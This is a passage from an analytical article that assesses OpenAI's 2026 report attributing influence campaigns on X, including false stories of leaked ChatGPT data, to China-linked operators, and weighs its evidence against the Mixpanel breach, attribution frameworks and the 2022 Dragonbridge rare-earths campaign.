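The advice probably did little to make such a system possible. Companies that sell cloud storage publish similar guidance, and the harder problem is copying large amounts of material from platforms that try to block automated collection. But the users had asked for a concept, not a working program. If they needed a document to show a superior, a page of general text may have been fairly useful. OpenAI does not say whether anyone built the system.

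OpenAI had seen a similar request before, when Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system. The system would track the travel of people whom the authorities categorised as Uyghur-related and high-risk. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China. In both cases the users wanted help with planning and paperwork, and there is no indication that ChatGPT did any of the monitoring.

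### The stories about leaked ChatGPT data

From late 2025, the X accounts that attacked OpenAI instead posted variations of one personal story, in which a leak of the writer's ChatGPT data had harmed the writer's life. OpenAI gives no details of the supposed harm. The accounts it checked were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had published only a few posts. X appears to have suspended them without prompting from OpenAI.

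As far as OpenAI could tell, the people behind these stories did not use ChatGPT to write them. They may have written the posts by hand or used another company's model, either of which would have avoided leaving a record with OpenAI. A different team from the "Tech and Tariffs" users may have run these accounts.

OpenAI thinks the aim was to damage its reputation, and compares the campaign with earlier Chinese operations against rare-earth companies. A first-person story is a reasonable way to do this, because companies lose customer data often enough to make it plausible.

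OpenAI called the allegations "entirely false", and CyberScoop quotes Nimmo as saying that the widespread breach they described "never happened". OpenAI is in the best position to know whether its systems leaked data, but it also has the strongest motive to deny a leak, so the public record is worth checking. That record includes a real leak from the same period.

### What happened at Mixpanel

The leak happened at Mixpanel, an American company whose software records how people use a website. OpenAI had installed that software on the site where developers manage their access to OpenAI's API, which lets other software use its models.

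Mixpanel says in *Our response to a recent security incident* that on 8 November 2025 it detected a "smishing" campaign, in which an attacker uses text messages to trick people into giving away login details or other access. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a set of customer data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and gave it a copy of the affected data on 25 November.

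OpenAI published its notice the next day. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack* reported that Mixpanel disclosed the incident on a Thursday, presumably 27 November, and that the attack had affected several of Mixpanel's customers.

The exported data may have included the following details about OpenAI's users:

- names and email addresses
- approximate location, down to the city
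- browser and operating system
- the websites that had referred them
- the ID numbers of their accounts or organisations

OpenAI said that the attacker did not get any conversations, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs. It warned affected people that criminals could use the information to write convincing phishing emails, and it stopped using Mixpanel.

The notice at first named only API users as affected, so Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* wrongly told readers that the incident "did not affect ChatGPT users". On 19 December OpenAI amended the notice to say that the leak had also affected "a limited number of ChatGPT users", namely those who had submitted a help center request or logged in to the developer site. The company said it had notified these people at the same time as everyone else, but did not say how many there were.

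### Did the posts refer to this leak?

Nothing in OpenAI's description of the posts suggests a connection to the Mixpanel incident. Its captions describe posts about ChatGPT data "being exposed" and about "data theft", but mention neither Mixpanel nor any other real incident. Reuters, Axios, CyberScoop and Tom's Hardware do not connect the posts to Mixpanel either. X's August statement, as the Washington Free Beacon quotes it, dealt only with posts about data centers and energy.

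The dates leave open whether the posts exploited news of the Mixpanel leak. OpenAI says that the campaign began in late 2025, after a Communist Party meeting that ended on 23 October. The leak wasn't public until 26 November, so any earlier posts can't have been a reaction to the news. Later posts could have exploited it. Windows Central's headline called the leak a "major data breach", which would have been useful to someone trying to frighten ChatGPT users. OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing the date of the first post.

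The operators had other news to draw on. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew a feature that had let people make their shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable through Google (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). OpenAI called the feature a "short-lived experiment" and attributed the privacy complaints to users clicking a sharing option without realising what it did.

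A second problem came to light in November. Some of the text people had typed into ChatGPT turned up in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches bring up their pages. TechSpot quoted Jason Packer, an analytics consultant who had investigated the problem, as saying that "nobody clicked 'share'" this time. OpenAI said the glitch had affected only a small number of search queries, and BGR's *A Glitch Caused ChatGPT To Leak Prompts In Unexpected Places* reports that the company has since fixed it.

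There is no evidence that the X accounts mentioned either problem. But anyone who had followed the news that autumn had some reason to believe a stranger's complaint about ChatGPT and privacy.

### Is "entirely false" accurate?

It is accurate as a response to the claim Nimmo was addressing. None of the three incidents was a widespread theft of ChatGPT users' data from OpenAI. A theft on that scale would normally leave traces outside the company, such as stolen records for sale or customer lawsuits, and none of the coverage of OpenAI's report mentions any.

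The phrase also fits the personal stories if the accounts were fake, since an invented person has no ChatGPT data to lose. A real customer whose email address had leaked through Mixpanel might also have complained from a new X account with few followers. But a whole set of such accounts told versions of the same story and repeatedly promoted the "Tech and Tariffs" posts, which is much harder to explain if they belonged to real customers.

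But "entirely false" is too strong as a statement about ChatGPT user data in general. OpenAI acknowledged in its 19 December correction that the Mixpanel leak affected some ChatGPT users, although the data came from a supplier's systems and included no conversations. In its June report, OpenAI denied that "ChatGPT user data had been compromised" without mentioning Mixpanel. A sentence about the leak would have made the denial more precise and pre-empted an obvious objection from readers who remembered the notice.

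## How did OpenAI trace the accounts to China, and how strong is the case?

OpenAI's attribution combines five claims, some much better supported than others. Strong evidence shows that the ChatGPT users were in China and that accounts on X posted what ChatGPT wrote for them. OpenAI has a reasonable case that the "Data Center Bandwagon" users worked for a government contractor, but it could not identify who employed the "Tech and Tariffs" users. "Tech and Tariffs" is plausibly linked to the stories about leaked ChatGPT data, though a different client may have ordered those stories.

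### Sorting the evidence

Investigators have no standard test for deciding who is behind an influence operation. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, proposed a way to organise the evidence. They distinguish three main kinds:

- Technical evidence consists of digital traces, such as IP addresses and website registrations.
- Behavioural evidence concerns what accounts do, such as when they post and whose posts they share.
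- Contextual evidence concerns the content, its language, the political situation and who benefits.

Pamment and Smith also sort evidence by who holds it. Anyone can examine open sources such as public posts, while companies hold proprietary evidence and governments hold classified evidence. They wrote a few months before ChatGPT came out, so their framework has no obvious place for chatbot prompts, which fit best as proprietary contextual evidence.

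| Claim | OpenAI's wording | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users in both clusters were in China | "likely" | Language, VPNs, working hours, subjects of the prompts | OpenAI |
| The "Data Center Bandwagon" users worked for a company with provincial government clients | "likely" | Work reports | OpenAI |
| The "Tech and Tariffs" users wrote like people in China's public security system | "consistent with"; institution unknown | Vocabulary and tasks | OpenAI |
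| X accounts posted ChatGPT's output | stated as fact | Matching text and images | OpenAI has the output; the posts were public |
| The "ChatGPT compromise" accounts belonged to the same X network as "Tech and Tariffs" | "likely" | Reposts, quote posts, account features | Public until X suspended the accounts |

OpenAI published almost no technical evidence. It mentions the VPNs but no IP addresses, phone numbers or payment details. It may have used such records without saying so.

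It also doesn't define "likely". *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) compares several scales that analysts use, and on one of them "likely" means roughly 60 to 79%. If OpenAI means the same thing, it accepts at least a one in five chance of being wrong about each claim, though it may just be writing cautiously.

A probability also differs from a level of confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), which adapts Pamment and Smith's framework, defines "moderate confidence" as meaning that the information is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration for a firmer judgement. An outsider would probably give most of OpenAI's claims that rating because they can't see the corroboration, even if OpenAI has good reason for high confidence.

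### Were the users in China?

Users in both clusters wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. Zhang said at OpenAI's event in June that the "Data Center Bandwagon" users were active during Beijing business hours, "when most Americans are asleep". OpenAI has not published the working hours of the "Tech and Tariffs" users.

Each of these clues is fairly weak on its own. People in Singapore also write Simplified Chinese and share Beijing's time zone, and many people use VPNs for privacy. The working hours would also suit a Chinese-speaking Californian who posts about politics after work, since 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing is 5 p.m. to 2 a.m. in California in January. A break in activity over Chinese public holidays would be better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't mention one.

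The clues are much stronger together. Someone in Singapore would not have needed a VPN to use ChatGPT, and a Californian would have had little reason to edit work reports for a company that apparently served Chinese provinces, or to ask for a risk assessment of crowds in Shanghai. The subjects of the prompts are probably the best evidence of location, because few people outside China have jobs that involve this kind of work.

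It also seems unlikely that someone framed China, although Pamment and Smith warn that operators can design a campaign to look like another country's work, and Microsoft warns of "false flag" campaigns. A forger would normally plant clues where the public could find them, but here the most incriminating material was in private conversations with a chatbot, and the posts on X were meant to look American. To deceive OpenAI's investigators, a forger would have had to invent a great deal of dull office work and hope that they read it. "Likely" therefore seems cautious for this claim.

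### Who employed the users?

OpenAI's evidence about who employed the "Data Center Bandwagon" users comes mainly from the users' own work reports. Zhang said there were "indications" of a link to a private Chinese technology company, and that the drafts suggested it was probably working for provincial governments. Zhang then gave the company's name to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to write a report in English from Chinese-language sources. CyberScoop describes the company as holding several contracts with regional governments.

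This is good evidence, because people have little reason to lie about their employer in a routine work report. It also gives OpenAI something to check, since Chinese authorities publish many procurement notices, and anyone with the company's name could probably use them to confirm at least some of the contracts.

A contract with a province would not show that the province paid for posts about American data centers. The province might have hired the company to monitor local complaints or run an official social media account. The company could have made the cartoons for another client or as a sample of its work. OpenAI's report says only that the work "appears consistent with" a commercial ecosystem that supports the priorities of the Chinese party-state.

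Nicholson, the host of the June event, found it odd that provincial officials would interfere in American politics, and compared it to Nebraska trying to disrupt the United Kingdom. Zhang had said earlier that the Communist Party works from the top down, so when one part receives a directive, similar messages tend to appear in others. Such a directive could explain a province's interest in data centers, but OpenAI has not published one.

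The word "likely" also covers three claims: that the users worked for a private company, that they belonged to its social media team and that the company served provincial governments. The chance that all three are true is lower than the chance that any one is. As a hypothetical example, if the first claim had an 80% chance of being true and each of the others had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 65%.

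OpenAI's case against the "Tech and Tariffs" users is weaker. In requests about subjects such as protests and petitioning, they repeatedly used terms that OpenAI associates with China's public security system, which includes the police. But contractors that sell monitoring services to the police would use the same terms, and so would local officials who write reports for the police, so the terms narrow down who the users might be but don't show who employed them.

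The user who wrote "water army" nearly admitted to running coordinated accounts. The phrase is weak evidence of who paid for them, because Chinese speakers also use it for commercial operations that promote products or attack competitors. The same user also told ChatGPT to produce material that would benefit the PRC. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were probably "supporting activities aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. That description could fit a police officer, a contractor or a patriotic volunteer, and OpenAI acknowledges that it could not establish the users' "precise institutional affiliation".

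Smith and colleagues rank attributions by precision. The least precise identify a country, the next identify an organisation, and the most precise include evidence that the organisation acted for a government, such as a procurement contract. OpenAI attributes "Tech and Tariffs" only to a country. For "Data Center Bandwagon", it identifies an organisation without naming it publicly, and has some evidence that the organisation worked for governments.

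Governments can also be involved to different degrees. Smith and colleagues adapt Jason Healey's scale for cyberattacks, which separates operations a state encourages from those it coordinates or orders. Posts that match official views can support a finding that a state encouraged an operation, but a finding that it ordered one requires evidence of direct command. OpenAI has published no such evidence for either cluster.

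### Matching ChatGPT's output to posts on X

OpenAI's strongest evidence links ChatGPT's output to posts on X. The company has the original text or image and can compare it with the public post. An identical cartoon of Trump sawing through his own ladder is better evidence of a link than a similar complaint that data centers are raising electricity bills, which two people might write independently.

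Matching a whole batch of posts is even more convincing. Nimmo described a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in February. Its operator asked for six or so tweets about Ukraine, and the investigators found six of them on X, all posted within about half a day. In its June report, OpenAI reproduces several posts containing ChatGPT's output but doesn't say how many it matched in total.

A match does not prove that the person who wrote the prompt also ran the X account. A writer at a contractor might send comments to a colleague or client to post, and an unrelated account might copy a cartoon after seeing it online. The time between ChatGPT producing an image and its first appearance on X would help rule out copying, but OpenAI didn't publish those times, though it has them.

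The distinction matters little to the case against "Data Center Bandwagon", because its users asked for posts in the voices of Americans. If a colleague published the posts, the user and the colleague both took part in the deception. The distinction matters more for "Tech and Tariffs", because OpenAI used that cluster's X accounts to connect it to a second set of accounts.

### The link to the stories about leaked data

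ChatGPT apparently did not write the stories about leaked data, so OpenAI's evidence for this link comes entirely from X. The evidence, which OpenAI calls "open-source behavioral indicators", consists mainly of reposts, quote posts and similarities between the accounts.

X accounts that had complained about leaked ChatGPT data reposted a post that ChatGPT wrote for a "Tech and Tariffs" user, which accused US intelligence agencies of hacking mobile networks. OpenAI says they also repeatedly interacted with other "Tech and Tariffs" accounts and amplified them. This is the best evidence that the two groups are linked, because few people would come across an account with almost no followers, and fewer would keep returning to it.

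**Quote posts.** On another occasion, accounts from both sets quoted (reposted with a comment) the same post by an unrelated, verified user within a few hours. A popular post can attract many quotes in an afternoon, so the timing alone means little. OpenAI checked all the accounts that had quoted the post and judged every one to be inauthentic. If that judgment is right, no ordinary users quoted the post, so its popularity with them can't explain the timing.

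The check would be more convincing if OpenAI had said how many accounts there were, since four fake accounts are more likely than forty to quote the same post by chance. The reasoning would also be circular if the investigators judged an account to be fake partly because it quoted this post along with other suspicious accounts, then treated its being fake as separate evidence of coordination.

The accounts that quoted the post were also all created in late 2025 and had few followers and few posts, and X suspended them all.

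These four pieces of evidence are closer to one or two, because they overlap. New accounts usually have few followers and few posts, and X may have suspended these accounts for the same features that made OpenAI suspicious, although X can also see login records that OpenAI can't. The creation dates would be stronger evidence if they were exact. Twenty accounts opened on the same afternoon would probably come from one source, but "late 2025" could cover several months, and people open fake accounts on X all the time.

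### Why the overlap with "Nine–emdash Line" was not enough

OpenAI found a similar overlap with "Nine–emdash Line", a Chinese operation it had exposed in October 2025, but drew a weaker conclusion. The X account that posted one of the Trump cartoons had also posted material purporting to show Ferdinand Marcos Jr., the president of the Philippines, taking drugs. "Nine–emdash Line" accounts had shared the same imagery earlier. One posted it as a video, while the "Tech and Tariffs" account posted a cartoon with the image embedded in it.

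OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection". It didn't explain why, but there are good reasons. Anyone can copy an image or video from X without knowing who posted it. Two separate teams might receive the same instructions about Marcos, or find the same material useful. OpenAI reports no reposts between the two operations and no posts that they published at about the same time, and the overlap it describes concerns a single account.

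OpenAI said the overlap "reinforces the impression of a nexus" of accounts promoting Chinese influence efforts, but the overlap supports little more than an impression. The reposts are better evidence because they connect particular accounts and ordinary users were unlikely to find the posts.

### How shared behaviour can mislead

Researchers have tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a statistical test. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes a method that links two accounts when their behaviour is "unexpectedly similar", such as when they share the same images or use hashtags in the same order. It is hard to know how much similarity to expect from unrelated people.

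Ignoring this can lead researchers to find connections that don't exist. An earlier study had reported signs of deliberate cooperation among the influence operations of thirteen states. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) re-examined that finding by comparing the operations with ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics during the same period. They ran 197 tests and found no statistically significant cooperation between any two states.

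The accounts from Qatar and those from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, for instance, reposted each other no more often than one would expect from people interested in the same subjects. The rate had seemed suspicious, but the test gave a p-value of 0.49, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about half the time.

OpenAI doesn't report how often two unrelated fake accounts on X repost each other or quote the same post within a few hours, which would be a useful comparison. Spam accounts may do so fairly often, especially if they follow the same popular users or search for the same words.

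Similar behavior is also weaker evidence of coordination when the accounts are very active. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Cuban operation. Two pairs of accounts had nearly the same score for similarity in hashtag use, about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair, because people who post constantly end up using many of the same popular hashtags.

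This partly helps OpenAI's case, because the "ChatGPT compromise" accounts had posted so little that they had few chances to overlap by accident. Silva and colleagues also give more weight to items that few accounts share, which supports treating the reposts of an obscure account as better evidence than a shared quote of a verified user.

But their method could not have tested these accounts, because it excludes any account with fewer than ten relevant posts and OpenAI's suspects had only a few. It also performed poorly on the one Chinese operation in the study. Different versions scored between 0.57 and 0.68 at separating the operation's accounts from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A human investigator who reads the posts may do better, but the results show that some operations' accounts behave much like ordinary ones.

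*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (2026) reports that the measured amount of coordination depends on what researchers assume would happen by chance. It also finds that combining several kinds of behaviour makes weaker coordination detectable, and that using four kinds halves the detection threshold. OpenAI was therefore right to look at both reposts and quote posts, provided that each adds information the other doesn't.

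Telling which operation an account belongs to is even harder. *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations* (2026) describes a score for each of four Twitter operations, based on that operation's posting patterns. Each score separated its own operation from ordinary users, but sometimes a different operation scored even higher. Two sets of accounts may therefore look alike because both are influence operations, even if different people run them.

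Coordination also doesn't always involve deception. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, point out that activists use social media to organise protests and boycotts. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), researchers have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination. This is less of a problem for OpenAI, because accounts in its report claimed to have suffered the same personal misfortune, which activists rarely do.

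### An example with invented numbers

Likelihood ratios are a way to combine several pieces of evidence. Each ratio is the chance of seeing one piece of evidence if a single operator ran both sets of accounts, divided by the chance of seeing it if unrelated operators ran them. Multiplying the starting odds that a single operator ran both sets by these ratios gives the updated odds.

The numbers here are invented, and OpenAI has published nothing that would allow a real calculation. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a single operator ran both the "Tech and Tariffs" and the "ChatGPT compromise" accounts.

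| Evidence (invented numbers) | Chance if one operator | Chance if unrelated operators | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set reposts obscure posts by the other | 30% | 1% | 30 |
| Both quote the same post within hours | 20% | 2% | 10 |
| Both consist of new accounts with few followers | 90% | 30% | 3 |

If the three pieces of evidence were independent, the combined ratio would be 30 × 10 × 3 = 900. The odds would rise to 900 to 9, or 100 to 1, which is a probability of about 99%.

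But they are probably not independent. Accounts that repost each other are likely to see many of the same posts, so they may quote the same one even if different people run them. If the ratio for the quote posts is therefore only 2, the combined ratio falls to 180 and the odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Silva and colleagues warn that their own combined scores are not true probabilities, because the kinds of behaviour they measure are also related.

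The 1% is the least certain number in the table. If unrelated fake accounts repost each other's obscure posts 10% of the time, the ratio for the reposts is only 3, and the final odds are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. An investigator who has never measured how often unrelated fake accounts do this could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Could several clients have rented the same accounts?

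Even if one operator ran all the accounts, it may have used them for more than one client. One client could have wanted cartoons about tariffs, for example, while another paid for stories about leaked ChatGPT data.

Fake activity is easy to buy. Pamment and Smith describe an experiment in which researchers bought more than 50,000 fake engagements for €300 and then reported them to the platforms. A month later, 80% of the accounts were still active. At such prices, a supplier could afford to use the same accounts for many small jobs.

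OpenAI's evidence can't rule out two clients with the same supplier, as the invented numbers show. Suppose the investigator splits the initial 10% equally, giving a 5% chance to one client and 5% to two clients with the same supplier. Both explanations predict the reposts, the shared quote posts and the new accounts equally well, so the combined ratio of 180 applies to both. Each rises to about 48%, and the probability of unrelated operators falls from 90% to about 5%.

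Some details fit the rental explanation. ChatGPT wrote posts for "Tech and Tariffs" but apparently none of the stories about leaked data, which might mean that different people produced the posts and the stories. Fake accounts also quoted an unrelated user's post, perhaps because someone had paid for the attention. But the operators may just have wanted the accounts to look like ordinary users or to join an existing conversation.

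Other details make a single client more likely. Both sets of posts attacked American technology policy or an American technology company, and two random customers would seldom share that interest. If this made one client three times as likely as two from the start, the final figures would be about 71% and 24%. One "Tech and Tariffs" user also described the "water army" as accounts the user operated, which sounds less like a customer buying reposts from a stranger. But a contractor could say the same about accounts it used for several clients, and two Chinese government offices could both want to criticise American technology.

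A full record of the accounts' posts would help show whether they were rented, because rented accounts often carry unrelated material, such as advertisements for gambling or cryptocurrency. OpenAI mentions no such material, but it shows only a few posts, and the accounts were too new to have a long history. Payment records or instructions from a client would settle the question more directly.

In its main assessment, OpenAI says the accounts were likely part of the same "X network", and a network can have several clients. Later in the report, it refers to "this operation targeting OpenAI", which suggests a single campaign with a single purpose. The evidence better supports the first, more cautious description.

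### What outsiders cannot check

Most of the evidence that the users were in China is internal to OpenAI, including the prompts, the uploaded work reports and the list of banned ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI published screenshots of posts but no list of the X accounts. X has suspended the "ChatGPT compromise" accounts, so even the public evidence is now hard to examine. Pamment and Smith note that researchers can usually study such material only if they downloaded it before the platform removed it.

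Axios, Reuters and CyberScoop relied on OpenAI's report and staff for the attribution, so their articles are not independent evidence of a link to China. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia* criticized an NPR story on an earlier case for citing only Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports. Research reports in this field often rely on other people's attributions too. Of the 59 that Pamment and Smith reviewed, 36 repeated someone else's attribution, and only ten of those 36 added their own evidence.

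When an audience member at the June event asked which detection methods the team could describe publicly, an investigator replied that "we have to be careful" about explaining exactly how they work. This caution is reasonable, since operators who knew the signals could avoid them. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users were already studying how Facebook detects fake accounts.

That reason doesn't obviously apply to the company's name or to the wording of a prompt about electricity prices. OpenAI may have worried about accusing the wrong company or being sued, though it hasn't said so. Pamment and Smith list lawsuits among the risks of public attribution.

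Pamment and Smith think it is unrealistic to expect companies to release their most sensitive data. They recommend that companies explain their methods and how each kind of evidence contributes to their confidence. OpenAI could have done more of this without helping the operators, by defining "likely", saying how many X accounts it had linked to each cluster, and counting the reposts between them. It could also have let independent researchers examine the prompts confidentially, although Pamment and Smith warn that researchers who depend on a company for access are unlikely to criticise it.

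The Chinese government has not disputed any particular part of the case. Its embassy in Washington said it did not know OpenAI's research, and complained about smears only in general terms. It also told Reuters that China was trying to make AI "a force for good and for all". China would probably have said much the same whether or not OpenAI was right, so the embassy's reply is little evidence either way.

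## Had China-linked operators targeted foreign companies and industries before?

Yes, in 2022 a large network of fake accounts attacked three foreign companies whose plans threatened China's dominance in rare earths. OpenAI calls that campaign a precedent for the false stories about leaked ChatGPT data, and argues that both followed Chinese economic plans. The two campaigns are similar, but their timing is weak evidence that the Chinese state ordered either one.

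### The campaign against rare-earth companies

Researchers call the network behind the 2022 campaign Spamouflage or DRAGONBRIDGE. It dates to at least 2019 and has used thousands of fake accounts on many platforms. In *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, Butler calls it the most prolific influence operation that Google's threat analysts track. Most of its output is low-quality material with no political message, and few people on YouTube or Google's Blogger respond to it.

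Mandiant, an American cybersecurity company, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) exposed the rare-earths campaign within about a day of each other in June 2022. ASPI's findings appeared in an article by Zhang (2022), *The CCP’s information campaign targeting rare earths and Australian company Lynas*. According to Zhang, the network had never before targeted a company for strategic purposes. Zhang later joined OpenAI, so OpenAI's comparison rests partly on its own investigator's earlier work.

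The Dragonbridge campaign against rare earth companies mainly targeted Lynas, an Australian company that was planning a processing plant in Texas with Pentagon funding. Lynas was the only significant producer of rare earths outside China. The fake accounts, most of them posing as Western women, accused Lynas of pollution, called for a boycott and warned investors not to buy its shares. Others posed as Texans worried about their health. They posted in a public social media group whose members were likely to agree with them, according to Industrial Cyber's *Chinese hackers use Dragonbridge campaign to target rare earth mining companies*, which quotes Mandiant's report at length.

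The operators started from a real dispute, as the "Data Center Bandwagon" users later did. In 2019, residents and activists in Malaysia raised concerns about a Lynas refinery there. Several reviews, including one by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found the company complied with the rules. The accounts combined photographs of the 2019 protests with unrelated medical pictures, such as one of a child near a mine in Guatemala. The later "Data Center Bandwagon" posts about electricity prices were much more accurate.

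Much of the work was careless. One account invited people to protests that had taken place three years earlier. Others replied to every tweet that used the hashtag #Lynas, and sometimes to tweets that mentioned Mark Lynas, an environmental writer with no connection to the company. Many accounts had English-looking names followed by random characters, or posted identical inspirational quotes, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing’s stake in rare earth mining*.

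In June 2022 the network also began attacking Appia, a Canadian mining company, after it announced a discovery in Saskatchewan on 1 June, and USA Rare Earth, after it announced a plant in Oklahoma. The network posted more often about Lynas after the company announced an additional $120 million Pentagon contract.

Few people reacted to the network's posts. Zhang points to a Facebook post with 126 likes, from an account that had never received a reaction before, but could not tell whether the likes came from real people. One seemingly genuine user, who posted about investments, said the pollution claims had shocked them. The network had more success on Twitter search, where its tweets ranked among the top results for "Lynas pollution", so people researching the company could have found them without following any of the fake accounts.

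Lynas and Appia told Reuters they had heard of the campaign from Mandiant, according to Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022). Two months after the campaign was publicized, Lynas's chief executive, Amanda Lacaze, said the company was still finding and reporting bot posts every day, The Japan Times (2022) reported.

### Did the campaigns follow China's five-year plans?

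China's leaders set out their economic priorities in five-year plans. The outline of the 14th plan, published in 2021, made "high end rare earth functional materials" a priority, and the campaign against Lynas came the next year. In October 2025 the Communist Party adopted recommendations for the 15th plan that gave AI a higher priority, and the stories about leaked ChatGPT data soon followed. OpenAI argues that in both cases fake accounts attacked private companies in industries that Beijing considered important to development and security. It adds that the later campaign coincided with a sharp escalation in the trade conflict, when Trump announced the additional 100% tariff.

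This argument has several weaknesses. ASPI began tracking the rare-earths posts in March 2022, about a year after the outline came out, whereas the ChatGPT stories began within weeks of the party meeting. If gaps of a few weeks and a year both count as matches, many unrelated campaigns would match too. Five-year plans also cover a large part of the economy. The 2021 outline listed AI among its frontier technologies, so OpenAI could have made the same argument about an attack on an AI company at any time in the next four years.

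The tariff announcement adds little because Trump dropped the threat after meeting Xi on 30 October 2025, a week after the party meeting ended. Most of the campaign against OpenAI therefore probably came later.

A better test would check whether attacks on companies in priority industries became more common after each economic plan, compared with attacks on other companies. OpenAI offers only two cases, and it chose the earlier one because it resembled the later one. Chinese operators have also attacked a commercial product for purely political reasons, not economic ones. In the "Sneer Review" operation, which OpenAI reported in 2025, they criticised a Taiwanese strategy game that they presented as an attack on the Communist Party, according to CryptoRank.

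Company news explains the timing in 2022 better than the plan does. The network began targeting Appia and USA Rare Earth after each announced new work, which suggests that the operators were following China's competitors and wanted to hinder them. OpenAI does not identify a similar announcement before the stories about ChatGPT.

Even a clear motive would not show who ordered the campaign, because any Chinese rare-earth producer, as well as the Chinese state, would have benefited if Lynas had failed in Texas. The two teams that exposed the campaign described its origin differently. Mandiant attributed it to a "pro-People's Republic of China (PRC) network", while Zhang called it a "Chinese Communist Party information operation", as Mining Weekly's *China-linked bots attacking rare earths producer ‘every day’* reported.

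In August 2023, Meta attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, which was stronger evidence of official involvement. The attribution does not establish who chose Lynas as a target. It also provides little information about the 2026 clusters, because OpenAI did not identify either of them as part of Spamouflage.

The comparison works better for methods than for timing, and it fits the data center posts at least as well as the stories about ChatGPT. In both Texas and the data center campaign, operators posed as Americans and used an existing local worry to argue against a new industrial project. Mandiant had warned in 2022 that similar operations might target competitors of Chinese companies in other industries. Because that warning came four years earlier, it is better evidence of a pattern than a plan matched to the events afterwards, although it was broad enough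 to cover many industries.

China dominated rare earths and had a lead to protect, whereas the United States leads in AI, as OpenAI acknowledges. Slowing American data centers would help China catch up.

### What OpenAI had found before June 2026

OpenAI had mostly described political targets in its previous reports on Chinese influence operations. The operation it exposed in October 2025 concentrated on China's neighbours. Its operators had ChatGPT write English posts about the environmental damage Vietnam was allegedly causing in the South China Sea, and others attacking President Marcos of the Philippines. They also requested large sets of Cantonese comments portraying Hong Kong democracy activists, including Jimmy Lai and Nathan Law, as criminals or traitors. A smaller share of the posts dealt with American politics, including the fentanyl crisis.

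OpenAI named the operation "Nine–emdash Line" after the nine-dash line, which marks China's claim to most of the South China Sea, and the long dashes in ChatGPT's text. The accounts resembled those of Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical links between the two operations. Often the only replies to the posts came from other accounts in the operation. One operator criticised two Hong Kong activists, then had ChatGPT write a reply praising them from a second account, perhaps to make the exchange look like a real argument. Some of the X accounts kept posting after OpenAI banned the operation's ChatGPT users.

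The February 2026 report was more revealing because one ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, had given an insider's account of a whole system of covert campaigns against critics and foreign opponents. The user had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on these campaigns, which the user called "cyber special operations". Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) covered the report on 25 February.

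In mid-October 2025 the same user asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. Takaichi had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the plan had six parts:

- posting and amplifying negative comments about Takaichi
- sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents
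- stirring up online pressure over the cost of living
- accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings
- encouraging anger at American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to help. Two weeks later the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the progress report and found it on X, the Japanese art site Pixiv and Google's Blogspot. The most popular meme they found on Pixiv had 108 views. According to the user, the platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

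The plan and the 2026 posts both used household costs and American tariffs as themes. The teams may have received similar instructions, but these subjects are obvious choices for anyone who wants to exploit discontent in the United States or an American ally.

The user also said that the wider effort had 300 operators in one province and equivalent teams in others. The tactics the user described included forging documents from an American county court, impersonating US immigration officials and announcing the death of a dissident who was still alive. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but it matched several of the claims to material online, including fake obituaries of the dissident and a website that it had already linked to Spamouflage.

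The user acknowledged that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but that fewer than 150 of them (less than 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, a newsletter that accompanied the February report, OpenAI argued that anyone who measures these operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". That is a good argument about harassment, since a threat can frighten a dissident even if nobody else reads it. It applies much less to comments about electricity bills, which can't change the debate unless people see them.

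The June 2026 report added the American data center industry and OpenAI itself to the list of China-linked operators' targets that OpenAI had reported. Users in both clusters also tried to harass Chinese dissidents, as earlier operations had often done, so AI was probably a new subject for people who already did this kind of work.

### The market for managing public opinion

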